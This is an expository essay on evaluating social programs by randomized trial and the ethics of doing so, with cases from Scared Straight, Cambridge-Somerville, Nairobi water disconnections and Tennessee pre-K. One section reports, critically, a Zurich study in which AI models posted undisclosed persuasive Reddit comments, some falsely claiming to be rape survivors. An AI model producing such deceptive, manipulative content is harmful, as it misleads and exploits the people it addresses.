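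Other defenders say that the visit is only meant to get a teenager's attention, so that counsellors can reach him afterwards. A former Rahway inmate made this argument in 1979, and the Texas trial happened to test it. Of the boys who had both the prison stay and counselling, 39 percent offended again, compared with 36 percent of those who had only the prison stay and 28 percent of those who had neither. The groups had about 40 boys each, too few to show that counselling made matters worse, but the combination had no visible advantage.

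Petrosino and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims to run a different kind of program should test it. But they admit a new trial would be hard to fund, because government agencies are reluctant to spend research money on something most experts already think is useless or harmful. Defenders can therefore keep saying that no one has tested the modern version.

### The visits after the trials

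Mental Floss' *When 'Scared Straight' Shocked 1970s Television Viewers* mentions a more favorable evaluation of the Rahway program, an analysis at Kean College in New Jersey that found less delinquency among participants over 22 months. This is probably Langer's study, which the reviewers excluded because it used a matched comparison group instead of random assignment.

California officials responded to the poor results of SQUIRES, which had begun at San Quentin prison in 1964, by ending the evaluation and keeping the program. The idea also spread to Australia, Canada, Germany and Norway. In 1991, Garth became the first British prison to try it, according to *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary by the university research unit MMU PERU.

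In 1999, American television showed *Scared Straight! 20 Years Later*, in which 10 of 12 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months. Again, there was no control group. A University of Maryland report to Congress had already listed Scared Straight among the programs that do not work, and the US Surgeon General reached the same conclusion in 2001.

Two years later, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to identify children at risk of crime and offer them tours of state prisons. In an earlier edition of the review, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Buehler (2004) sympathized with the lawmakers' motives. Gangs were recruiting children of 11 and 12, and desperate parents wanted somebody to intervene. One opponent of the law pointed out that it would revive Scared Straight. Illinois had run its own trial at Menard prison in 1979, and the evaluators had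 advised against continuing the tours.

In 2011, Shapiro returned with *Beyond Scared Straight*, a weekly series that became the cable channel A&E's highest-rated program ever. Two US Justice Department officials, Robinson and Slowikowski, responded with a newspaper article headlined "Scary -- and ineffective". Meanwhile, Petrosino was getting letters from people who had found his review online and wanted to know how to enrol a child.

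The prison's former warden, Bob Hatrak, has not changed his mind either. Prison Legal News' *50 Years After Starting “Scared Straight”* (2024), which credits him with founding the program, describes an interview in which Hatrak, then 83, dismissed the research and said that he "would do it again".

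## Deciding whether it is right to randomize people

Most of the agencies Finckenauer approached did not join his lottery for prison visits, and some that joined did not follow it. Whatever their reasons, a caseworker who believed the visits helped would have had a decent moral case for refusing to assign them by lottery.

A caseworker knows a boy who seems to be heading for serious trouble, and she has a program that she thinks will help him. The evaluator wants to toss a coin to decide whether he gets it. She must then either send him home without it or give him something nobody has properly tested. Either way, the evaluator is using him to produce knowledge that will mostly benefit other people, and he may be too young or too poor to argue. The number of people who will benefit later does not answer this objection, because the caseworker's duty is to the boy.

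### Equipoise and scarcity

The usual justification for randomizing people is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better for them. If nobody knows whether a prison visit will help a boy or harm him, assigning him by chance does not deprive him of anything he clearly ought to have. A caseworker may feel certain that a program works, but she has never seen how her clients would have done without it. Equipoise therefore depends on uncertainty among informed people in general, and can exist even when one caseworker is confident.

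Equipoise works less well as a defence of randomizing when a program hands over something of obvious value. Families know they would like a rent subsidy, even if researchers are unsure what it does for the children ten years later. Scarcity is the better defence here, provided there isn't enough money for everyone. If 400 pupils apply for 200 places in a club, 200 will go without whatever the head teacher does, and a lottery is at least as fair as serving whoever applies first. A lottery does have a drawback if the staff can tell who needs a place most, because it ignores that knowledge. The head teacher could reserve 20 places for urgent cases and draw lots for the other 180, but then the trial would not measure the club's effect on those 20 pupils.

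A third argument is that an untested program is already an experiment without a control group. In 2018, newspapers criticized the publisher Pearson Education for randomly assigning schools to different versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed students encouraging messages and one showed none. Nobody seems to have objected to the earlier software, which had no messages, and few people would have minded if Pearson had added them for everyone. But the students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so Pearson could easily have made its product worse for everyone without finding out. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, describe ordinary life as often just "the A condition of an A/B test that was never conducted". (An A/B test is a randomized comparison of two options.) The same reasoning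 supports holdback groups, the users a company randomly leaves without a new AI feature.

This argument shows that a trial is no worse than giving everyone the untested program, but both could still be unacceptable. Someone who thinks Pearson should have asked first can consistently object to both.

### Cabot's coin toss

Richard Cabot, the Boston physician who designed the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, had to decide whether to randomize people a decade before the Nuremberg Code of 1947 set out rules for experiments on them. His staff had matched 650 boys into 325 pairs on 142 variables. Between November 1937 and May 1939, they tossed a coin for each pair to decide which boy would get a counsellor. The project's own report later gave a statistical reason for using a coin, which was that a person choosing between the two boys might show the same bias every time.

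Using a coin toss to decide which boys received counselling was fairly defensible by later standards. Cabot had urged social workers to evaluate their work, so he presumably thought the value of counselling was an open question. The project also could not have helped all 650 boys, since wartime shortages forced it to drop 72 of the pairs in 1942. A modern ethics board would worry more about consent. Schools, police, churches and welfare agencies had referred the boys, many of them as likely delinquents, and the board would ask what the families knew about this and whether they could refuse. The boys who were not counselled did no worse in later life than those who were, and on some measures did better.

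### Reducing the cost to participants

Evaluators can make a trial easier on the people in it, though each way of doing so gives up some information.

With a waiting list, the control group gets the program when the trial ends. Staff and families accept this more readily than a flat refusal. But it also ends the comparison, so the evaluators cannot detect harm that appears later. If the program is harmful, the control group will have been promised the same harmful program. People who expect help next year may also put off looking for it elsewhere, which would make the program look better than it is.

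A staged rollout suits a program that cannot start everywhere at once. Suppose a city has twelve schools and can train staff at three of them each term. If it draws lots for the order, evaluators can compare three schools with nine in the first term, six with six in the second and nine with three in the third. No school waits longer than the training schedule already requires. After the third term, every school has the program, so slow harm again goes undetected. The results are also less precise, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so twelve schools of 100 pupils provide less information than 1,200 pupils drawn individually.

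Researchers can also test two versions of a program against each other, so that everybody gets one. This comparison cannot show whether either version is better than no program. If prison visits with and without shouting each led 13 more teenagers in 100 to reoffend, the trial would show no difference between them.

Consent lets people refuse, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, and a government that plans to impose a policy on everyone needs to know how it affects both groups. According to Vogt, Heck and colleagues in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, ethics boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials when asking for it would make the trial impracticable, for example by making its results uninformative. If advance notice would spoil a test, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests that researchers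 can explain it to people afterwards, though by then it is too late for them to refuse.

Many medical trials also have an independent monitoring board, which sees the results as they come in and can stop the trial. The board needs to fix its stopping rule in advance, because every extra look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. If it tests at the 5 percent level at five evenly spaced points, it will find at least one significant difference in about 14 percent of trials of a program that does nothing. Boards often require much stronger evidence at early looks, such as a result that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. Under that rule, a board that saw 60 truants in the after-school club against 40 among the controls would let the club continue. A board could reasonably require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, particularly when the participants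 are children.

A board stops a trial early when the gap between the groups looks unusually large, so the gap at that moment tends to exaggerate the true effect. For many social programs, evidence of harm also comes too late. A prison visit takes three hours and any arrests follow months afterwards, so the board can protect only the teenagers who have not yet gone.

Evaluators can also change the odds of assignment during a trial, so that later entrants are more likely to get whichever arm is doing better. *Beyond ATE* (2025) notes that designers usually aim for either precise estimates or participants' welfare, without weighing one against the other. Assigning fewer people to the worse arm leaves a smaller group for comparison, and evaluators can only do this when outcomes arrive quickly.

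### Why people object to trials

Even a harmless trial can attract more criticism than an untested policy. Meyer and colleagues showed this in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections from catheters. Some read that he would print safety precautions on the back of doctors' badges, and some that he would print them on posters. Others read that he would randomly assign patients to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster. On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the trial 2.74. Healthcare workers gave similar answers.

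In the four studies where researchers sorted participants' reasons, 18 percent of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although the policy descriptions did not mention consent either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, proposed a simpler explanation, that people dislike a trial only as much as they dislike its worse arm. Suppose 30 percent of guests cannot eat a dessert with dairy and a different 30 percent cannot eat one with peanuts. Serving everyone the same dessert would be a problem for 30 percent of the guests, but assigning the desserts at random would be a problem for 60 percent, even though none of them objects to trials in themselves.

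Meyer and colleagues' percentages fit this explanation quite well. In a scenario about genetic testing, 15.5 percent of one group objected to the first policy and 8.8 percent of another group objected to the second, for a total of 24.3 percent. In a third group, 21.2 percent objected to the trial. But each participant had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how the same person would have rated both policies. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the trial and 3.44 for the policy each person liked less. They did not reanalyse the other two, about the catheters and some blood pressure drugs. They argued that those descriptions gave people other reasons to object to the trial, because only the director running it seems to know of two ways to save lives and to withhold one from each patient.

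In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a randomized trial comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the trial below whichever policy they themselves liked less, and 24 percent objected to the trial while objecting to neither policy. Dislike of the less favored policy therefore explains only some of the objections. Forty-four percent ranked the trial as the worst of the three options, and 37 percent ranked it as the best.

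Researchers disagree about how general the aversion is. Another team reproduced it when they repeated one of the original studies, but mostly failed to find it in six studies with altered scenarios. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the team changed so many details that nobody can tell which ones mattered.

People may also be less hostile to trials when they have to make the decision themselves. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent picked a trial as the most morally appropriate option. But when other participants knew that their choice might determine what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose the trial, as did 67 percent of a small group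 of welfare officials and practitioners. The stakes were low, since the policies were a letter and a reminder inside the refrigerator. Participants also had a chance to earn money from what the trial revealed. They might choose differently if a policy could hurt people.

### Water disconnections in Nairobi

In 2018, Nairobi's water utility was trying to get landlords in informal settlements to pay their bills. It had lent them money to connect their compounds to the mains, but many had paid little or nothing. In *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements*, Coville, Galiani and colleagues (2020) tested whether threatening to disconnect their water would make landlords pay. They identified compounds with large debts and randomly chose 327 to receive a disconnection notice. The utility delivered 299 notices and cut off 96 compounds, about three quarters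 of which had tenants. It exempted another 996 indebted compounds from disconnection during the study.

Within a month, 41 percent of landlords in the notice group had paid something, compared with 11 percent of controls. Nine months later, a survey found no significant difference in tenants' well-being or access to piped water. This offers only limited reassurance, because the utility had reconnected most compounds by then and the survey was a poor measure of the time without water. Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics* reports that some compounds had no water for up to nine months. Fewer than a third of compounds in the notice group were cut off during the study, so even serious harm to tenants in those compounds would barely change the group's average. The confidence interval also includes a drop of about 11 percentage points in the share of compounds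 with a working connection.

According to *Development RCTs are good actually*, critics complained that the researchers had not obtained explicit consent and that the intervention was not meant to benefit the people subjected to it. The landlords had signed contracts that allowed the utility to disconnect their water, but their tenants, most of whom paid for water as part of the rent, had not.

Three of the researchers answered that the study "did not alter the service disconnection practices of Nairobi Water" and affected only which nonpaying households got notices. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *IRB Statement on Nairobi Water* (2020), one of the two ethics boards withheld approval until the researchers assured it that the study would not make participants more likely to lose their water. However, the World Bank's *Turning pipe dreams into reality* describes the study as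 a test of "increased enforcement", and New Frame found it unclear whether the utility would have made substantial disconnections anyway.

If the utility would have cut off 96 of the 1,323 indebted compounds without the study, each would have faced a risk of about 7 percent. The lottery raised the risk to 29 percent for compounds in the notice group and removed it for the rest, so before the draw nobody was worse off. If the utility would have cut off only 20, the study caused most of the disconnections. The utility had certainly cut off some already, since its staff found 28 of the 327 compounds in the notice group disconnected when they came to deliver the notices.

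The ethicist MacKay, in *Enforcing Payment for Water Services*, thinks the researchers' defence would permit too much even if it were true. If a trial only has to treat people no worse than they would otherwise be treated, researchers in an unjust society can treat participants unjustly. He compares the case to trials in the 1990s that gave some pregnant women with HIV a placebo instead of a proven drug regimen because their countries could not afford it. In his view, a government must not assign people to anything it could reasonably expect to be worse than the best proven policy it can sustain. He is unsure whether the Nairobi trial broke this rule, because free water for everyone may not have been sustainable.

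The poor service makes the threat of disconnection harder to defend. In one settlement, the share of piped compounds that had received water in the past week fell from 95 percent in 2014 to 40 percent in 2018. Africa Is a Country's *When economists shut off your water* (2023) quotes a resident who still had to pay for a dry connection as saying "you pay for air". The researchers could at least have had someone phone the tenants of disconnected compounds every week and get the water restored for any who were in trouble.

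### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. They randomly varied the kind of reply each post received. Some replies were generic, while others were tailored to the poster's age, sex and politics, as guessed from earlier posts. Several comments falsely claimed personal experiences, including surviving rape. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its members learned of the experiment only when the moderators announced it in April 2025.

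The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems could be. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. After the outcry, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

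Unlike the Nairobi researchers, the Zurich team could not claim that the forum's members would have received much the same treatment anyway. Scarcity could not justify the experiment either, because nobody was competing for a place. The only remaining justification was the value of the knowledge, but the researchers could have obtained much of it from volunteers who had agreed to argue with someone who might be an AI. Suspicious volunteers might have been harder to persuade, but that loss of realism does not seem large enough to justify inventing a rape survivor to persuade strangers.

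### Where consent or risk rules a trial out

American ethics boards judge research by three principles from the Belmont Report of the late 1970s: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of a trial that assigns people to smoke, which beneficence forbids because the researcher might physically harm them. Researchers can still randomly offer smokers help with quitting, since this exposes nobody to additional smoke.

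The trials of Scared Straight put new prison visits in a similar position. Starting a program of visits now in order to test it would be hard to defend. But if a city were going to run visits anyway, a lottery that kept half the teenagers at home would expose fewer of them to the risk.

A trial is unethical if it poses more than a slight risk and people do not know about it or cannot freely refuse. A landlord's signature is poor evidence that his tenants accept losing their water, and a prisoner may agree to almost anything he thinks will please the parole board.

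Consent is also not enough to justify a trial that is too small to answer its question, because the trial exposes people to a possible harm that the evaluators will probably fail to detect.

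## Following participants for long enough: the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

A trial can be large enough to answer its question and still end too soon. If evaluators had checked on the Cambridge-Somerville boys only in 1948 or only in 1956, they would have concluded that the counselling made no difference. Joan McCord followed up in the 1970s and reported harm. Her successors counted deaths through the end of 2017 and found no clear difference between the counselled men and the control group. Some of these changes in the findings could be real effects of the counselling that took decades to appear, but some may come from how researchers chose and counted the men.

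### Directed friendship

Richard Cabot thought reformatories did not work. He had written the foreword to a 1930 study of men from a Massachusetts reformatory, and was appalled that 80 percent of them had gone back to crime, according to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022). He wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble, and to improve their lives as well as keep them out of court. A foundation named after his late wife provided $500,000. Cabot died in May 1939, less than four weeks before the counselling began.

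The boys were between 5 and 13 years old and lived in working-class districts. The staff recruited about as many "average" boys as "difficult" ones, so that joining the project would not mark a boy as a delinquent. In a method called "directed friendship", counsellors, most of them trained social workers, visited about twice a month for an average of 5.5 years. Over half of the boys received tutoring, and more than 100 received medical or psychiatric care. McCord reports that a quarter went to summer camps, though Gottfredson puts the share at almost half.

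Gottfredson found that only 12 of the 325 matched pairs had their own coin toss, although most accounts describe one for every pair. The staff assigned eight more pairs without a toss because they were under pressure to start the counselling. They arranged the rest in about 45 sets of similar pairs, usually eight or nine to a set, with the boys in two columns. One toss per set then decided which column would get counsellors. This method is still random, but if whoever filled in the columns tended to put the more worrying boys on the same side, fewer than 60 tosses would balance hidden differences less reliably than 300 would.

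In 1942 the staff dropped 72 of the 325 pairs. The first follow-up used court records for all 325, but every later one has covered only the remaining 253.

### No effect in 1948 or 1956

In 1948 the boys were between 14 and 22. Edwin Powers and Helen Witmer found that 96 of the counselled boys and 92 of the controls had appeared in court, on 264 and 216 charges respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Eight counselled boys and 15 controls had gone to institutions for older offenders, a difference that favoured the program. Witmer also read the case files and came to suspect that the program had helped some boys and harmed others. She thought the boys who benefited most already had other support, while many of the seriously troubled ones seemed worse off. McCord later looked for this pattern in her own data and found no sign of it.

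In 1956, when the men were between 22 and 30, William and Joan McCord looked for the later benefits that the project's staff had expected. By then, 107 counselled men and 95 controls had been convicted of a serious crime, but the counselled men had fewer convictions in total, 315 against 344. About a tenth of the men had become alcoholics, and the groups did not differ significantly.

### McCord's findings in middle age

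Joan McCord began her second follow-up in 1975, and by 1979 her team had located records for 494 of the 506 men. Earlier researchers had relied on court records. She added death certificates and records from mental hospitals and alcoholism clinics, and sent the men questionnaires about their work, health and families. The table gives some results from the first phase.

| Outcome | Source | Counselled men | Controls |
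|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction as an adult | Official records | 168 of 253 | 168 of 253 |
| Two or more crimes, among men with a record | Official records | 78% | 67% |
| Death | Official records | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Treatment for alcoholism | Official records | 7% | 8% |
| Mental hospital treatment for other conditions | Official records | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| White-collar or professional job | Questionnaires | 29% | 43% |

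Among the men who had died, those who had been counselled died about six years younger, on average, than the controls. Among those who had been in mental hospitals, the counselled men had more serious diagnoses than the controls. In the questionnaires, counselled men were significantly more likely to report alcoholism and stress-related illnesses such as high blood pressure. Two thirds of the counselled men who replied nevertheless thought the project had helped them.

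*Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) also combined several bad outcomes, including serious crime, into a single measure. Forty-two percent of the counselled men had at least one of these outcomes, compared with 32 percent of the controls. If the counselling had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about two times in a hundred.

### Deaths up to 2017

Brandon Welsh, who took over the study after McCord's death, began a fourth follow-up in 2016. In their 2019 paper on mortality, Welsh and colleagues confirmed the deaths of 231 counselled men (91.3 percent) and 215 controls (85.0 percent). The gap is statistically significant, but both percentages count the men the researchers could not find (5 counselled men and 13 controls) as alive. Of the men they did find, 93 percent of the counselled group and 90 percent of the controls had died, a difference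 that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also compared the men pair by pair. In 36 pairs, one man had died and the other had not, and only these pairs can show a difference in deaths between the groups. The counselled man had died in 23 of them and the control in 13. If counselling had no effect on deaths, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

Almost everyone born in the 1920s and 1930s will soon be dead, so how early the men died is more informative than how many have died. Counselled men died at a rate 18 percent higher than controls over the same period, a hazard ratio of 1.18 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.41). The median age at death was 69 for the counselled men and 70 for the controls.

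Welsh and colleagues took this to suggest that the harm McCord observed "did not persist". That is an odd way to describe deaths, which are permanent. The interval also includes a death rate 41 percent higher for the counselled men, so the result is not good evidence that the counselling was safe. It seems more likely that the harm was always uncertain. Only 18 counselled men and 14 controls died before the age of 40, and a difference of four deaths is weak evidence of harm. McCord had reported a difference in deaths before 35. The criminologists Farrington and Hawkins commented that the harm found in middle age may have been rather weak from the start.

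### Weaknesses in the evidence of harm

McCord's 1978 paper contains 43 comparisons between the groups, 15 on crime, 15 on health and 13 on family, work and leisure. Seven of the differences were significant. Chance alone would produce about two, one in each direction, but all seven favoured the controls. This is evidence that the program did harm, but it is weaker than it looks because the outcomes overlap. Heavy drinkers are more likely to be ill and to have poor jobs, so if chance put a few more future drinkers in the counselled group, several comparisons would go against the program together. McCord's single measure of bad outcomes avoids the problem of many tests only if she chose what to include before she saw the separate results.

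The finding about repeat offending has a different problem: it compares only the men with criminal records, and they were not chosen at random. If the counsellors had kept 30 boys out of court who would otherwise have had a single conviction, the remaining offenders in the counselled group would have included a larger share of repeat offenders, and this success would have made the program look harmful. That is unlikely, because the two groups had equal numbers of convicted men, but it is still safer to compare everyone. If 168 men in each group had records, 131 counselled men and 113 controls had committed two or more crimes. That is 52 percent of all the counselled men and 45 percent of all the controls, a gap that chance would produce about 11 times in a hundred. McCord's exact count of men with records may have been slightly different, but this would not change the result much. In 1956,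 the counselled men also had fewer convictions in total than the controls.

The 14-point gap in occupations is based on questionnaires that only 113 counselled men and 122 controls returned, less than half of each group. Some of the gap could have come from differences between the two groups' families. Welsh and colleagues report that 15 percent of the controls' fathers had professional or white-collar jobs, compared with 10 percent of the counselled boys' fathers. Ninety-seven of the counselled boys had no father at home, compared with 80 of the controls. However, more of the controls' fathers were unemployed.

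In 1978, McCord also ignored the pairs. When she could not find a man, she kept his partner in the analysis, so the remaining groups no longer matched exactly. *Cohort Profile* reports that her reasons are unknown. Ignoring the pairs probably did not matter much, because she was missing similar numbers from each group (12 counselled men and 14 controls), and she still found harm when she reanalysed the data using the pairs in 1981.

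### The pairs dropped in 1942

The most serious doubt concerns the 72 pairs that the staff dropped. When they dropped a counselled boy, they also dropped his partner, which kept the groups equal in size. But they chose which pairs to drop partly by how the counselled boy was doing, without regard to how his partner was doing.

In a hypothetical program with no effect, 100 counselled boys are each matched with a control, and 30 boys in each group will later be convicted of a crime. The staff drop the 22 counselled boys who are doing best, none of whom would have been convicted. Their partners are dropped too, and if the matching was no better than chance, about 7 of those 22 controls would have been convicted. Of the 78 boys left in each group, 30 counselled boys (38 percent) and 23 controls (29 percent) will be convicted. The program would therefore look harmful, by nearly as much as the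 10 points that separated McCord's groups on her combined measure. Better matching would reduce the bias, because the partner of a boy who was doing well would probably be doing well too.

Whether this happened depends on which boys the staff dropped, and accounts of that differ. Gottfredson, drawing on the project's own report, describes most of them as having "relatively few needs" and none as "difficult". Dropping such boys would favour the controls, as in the example. Welsh and colleagues list other criteria, including how far away the family had moved, how much effort the counsellor had already spent, and how well the boy cooperated. If the staff mainly dropped boys who refused to cooperate, the cut would have made the counselling look better than it was. Welsh and colleagues attribute the cut to wartime shortages such as petrol rationing, while McCord wrote of a shortage of counsellors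 in 1941.

The boys' characteristics before the program give Gottfredson's account some support. The project's staff compared the remaining groups on 20 of these and found no significant differences, but she noticed that 19 of the 20 favoured the controls. The differences were small and many of the characteristics were probably correlated, so this pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the 20 comparisons were independent. Still, it is what one would expect if the staff had removed the counselled boys with the best prospects.

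If the cut did favour the controls, it could have made the counselling look harmful when it was not. It could also have made the number of convictions equal when the counselling had slightly reduced them. A researcher could reduce this uncertainty by tracing the 144 boys who left the study in 1942, at least in death records, and comparing all 650 boys in the groups originally assigned by coin toss.

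McCord's claim still has some support. None of her comparisons significantly favoured the counselled men, and her second analysis addressed the complaint about pairs. She also had a possible explanation, since much of the harm seemed to fall on boys who had gone to summer camp more than once. But citing the study as proof that counselling damaged these boys overstates what she found. The study is much better evidence against a large benefit. With 168 convicted men in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points fewer convictions to about 8 points more, before any allowance for the cut. Five and a half years of friendly visits seem unlikely to have prevented a large share of these men's crimes.

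### Waiting for the men's full criminal records

Welsh's team is now tracing the men's offending over their whole lives, which could show whether counselled men who offended continued for longer. In a conference abstract, Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane also announced a reanalysis of McCord's data on offending, with separate results for the type, number and seriousness of crimes. This might settle whether the difference in repeat offending depends on how researchers count crimes.

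The lifetime results do not seem to have appeared yet. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still used previously analysed data, which cover the men's offending only up to an average age of 47. Most people who commit crimes do so when they are young, so another 40 years of records may not change the totals much. The added records also cannot correct for the 1942 cut if they cover only the same 253 pairs.

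### What a long follow-up can add

Some outcomes take decades to happen. Nobody could have compared these boys' careers or lifespans in 1948, however carefully they designed the study. A program can also have an early effect that later fades or reverses. *Long-Term Follow-Ups of Criminological Experiments* (2021) reviews 20 experiments whose researchers followed people for 10 to 72 years. The effects were mostly good and often lasted, but some were harmful, and some grew or shrank over time. Stopping early can therefore hide a benefit as well as a harm. (Researchers may also be keener to go back to a program that worked, which would make this collection look better than social programs in general.)

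Long follow-ups have drawbacks. An agency that has to decide next year whether to keep a program cannot wait decades for results. By the time McCord published her findings, the program had been closed for more than 30 years, and it is hard to know how well they apply to a modern mentoring scheme. Each new follow-up also adds outcomes, which raises the chance of a false alarm, and researchers lose contact with some participants over time.

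An evaluator can reduce these problems by planning for a long follow-up before the trial starts. She can get permission to link participants to school, court or death records, which costs less than finding people again and covers many who would never answer a questionnaire. She can also choose a few main outcomes for each later date and count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. She can then report early results when officials need them and correct them later.

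### Pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

A trial of pre-kindergarten in Tennessee found that the program's effects reversed within a few years. The state pays for a year of schooling for children from low-income families before they start kindergarten. In the school years beginning in 2009 and 2010, some sites had more applicants than places, so they offered places by lottery. The trial covered 2,990 children. Unlike adults on a waiting list for counselling, children who missed out could not get a place a year later, because by then they were due to start kindergarten. Researchers could therefore keep comparing the two groups as they moved through school.

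Lipsey, Farran and Durkin (2018) report that at the end of the pre-kindergarten year, children who had attended the program did better than the controls on a set of achievement tests. The gains were largest for non-native English speakers and children who had started with the lowest scores. By the end of kindergarten the advantage had mostly disappeared, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Pre-K Can Be Bad for Some Kids*.

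Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, followed the children through sixth grade, when they were about 12. The researchers found that children assigned to pre-kindergarten scored lower than the controls on state tests in every grade from third to sixth, with the largest gap in sixth. The pre-kindergarten group also had more disciplinary infractions, worse attendance and more children in special education. The program had no detectable effect on whether children repeated a grade.

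This is stronger evidence of late harm than McCord had. The trial was nearly six times as large, and the later results came from the state's education records rather than from families who answered a letter. The harm also appeared in test scores, which any evaluator of a school program would measure. The four years of lower scores come from the same children, though, so they are not four independent confirmations.

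The early gains are less certain than the later losses. Researchers gave the first tests only to 1,076 children whose parents had consented, while the later results came from state records for the full sample. If different kinds of parents consented in the two groups, the early tests could have exaggerated the gain. Part of the apparent reversal would then come from comparing different sets of children, but the later losses would remain.

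Dale Farran, one of the researchers, blames the way such programs teach. In Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, she criticizes group lessons in letters and numbers, rigid control of behaviour, and story times in which each question has one right answer. She would prefer more exploration and outdoor play. Her explanation is plausible, but the lottery decided only which children were offered a place, not how they were taught, so it cannot show whether a more playful program would have done better.

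Other researchers consider Tennessee an outlier. Florida International University's *Students who attended Miami-Dade public school pre-K outperformed peers in 18-year study* reports that, of the 27,814 students tracked, those who had gone to public pre-kindergarten had the best third-grade marks and test scores, ahead of those who had gone to private centres or to childcare in someone's home. It also describes similar results from Boston, Tulsa and North Carolina.

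The Miami children did not get their places by lottery, so their parents may have differed in ways that affected their schoolwork. The Miami study also compared kinds of childcare, whereas the Tennessee trial compared children offered a place with those left on the waiting list, whatever care their families then arranged. Miami's public classrooms could be better than the childcare available nearby even if Tennessee's program did harm. Heubeck and Vilcarino note in *Does Pre-K Give Kids a Lasting Edge?* (2026) that the Miami researchers neither observed the public classrooms nor evaluated the children's behaviour. The study therefore doesn't show whether those children got into more trouble at school, as the Tennessee children did.

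## Measuring outcomes as well as satisfaction: debriefing after trauma

Evaluators learn only about the outcomes they measure, however long they follow people, and the easiest outcome to measure is whether people liked the program. Participants generally liked psychological debriefing, a single session of guided talk soon after a frightening event. Emergency planners adopted it before any randomized trial had shown that it worked.

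### The session and the theory behind it

Mitchell described the best-known version of debriefing in 1983, for ambulance crews, and Dyregrov adapted it in 1989. Bisson (2000), in *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, sets out Dyregrov's seven stages. The debriefer first explains the purpose and says that participants need only say why they are there and what part they played in the event. Participants then go over what happened and whether they had expected it. Next they describe what they thought, saw, heard, smelled, tasted and touched. The fourth stage, usually the longest, draws out emotions such as fear, helplessness and guilt. The debriefer then tells participants these reactions are normal and describes others they may notice later, such as nightmares. The last two stages cover ways of coping and where to get help if symptoms have not eased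 after four to six weeks.

The session is meant to reduce distress and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). For more than a month, people with PTSD relive the event in flashbacks or nightmares, avoid reminders of it, and stay tense and watchful. The theory was that people who talked early would come to terms with their feelings before avoiding them became a habit. The idea had a military precedent in the Second World War, when General Marshall, the US Army's chief historian, held long battlefield debriefings to find out what had happened. He described their effect on the soldiers as "spiritually purging".

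By the time *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed the evidence, practitioners had debriefed train drivers who had seen people jump under their trains, jurors in disturbing murder trials, and nurses in cancer care. Some British police forces and some banks in Britain and Australia made the session compulsory. Employers seem to have hoped it would also protect them from lawsuits.

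### Trials with patients

Bisson had used debriefing as a psychiatrist in the British Army and wanted to test it. At the burns unit for South Wales, he and his colleagues randomly assigned patients to a debriefing, alone or with a partner, or to no intervention. The sessions took place about six days after the burn and lasted 45 minutes on average. *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997) reports that 16 of the debriefed patients (26 percent) had PTSD thirteen months after the burn, compared with four of the controls (9 percent). The interviewer did not know which patients had been debriefed.

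The debriefed patients had started out worse off, which may explain some of this apparently serious harm. Their burns covered 6.3 percent of the body on average, compared with 4.2 percent for the controls, and more of them had been in accidents that injured other people. The recruiter held the list of random assignments, and Bisson thinks this may have allowed more of the distressed patients into the debriefing group. His thesis, which counts the patients slightly differently, reports 15 cases of PTSD among 57 debriefed patients and 5 among 46 controls. By this count, the difference is not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.93, confidence interval 0.98 to 8.80). The count also leaves out patients who never came to their debriefing, whom an intention-to-treat analysis would include.

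When Bisson adjusted for the patients' initial distress and the size of their burns, debriefing no longer predicted their symptoms. He concluded that it most likely had no effect.

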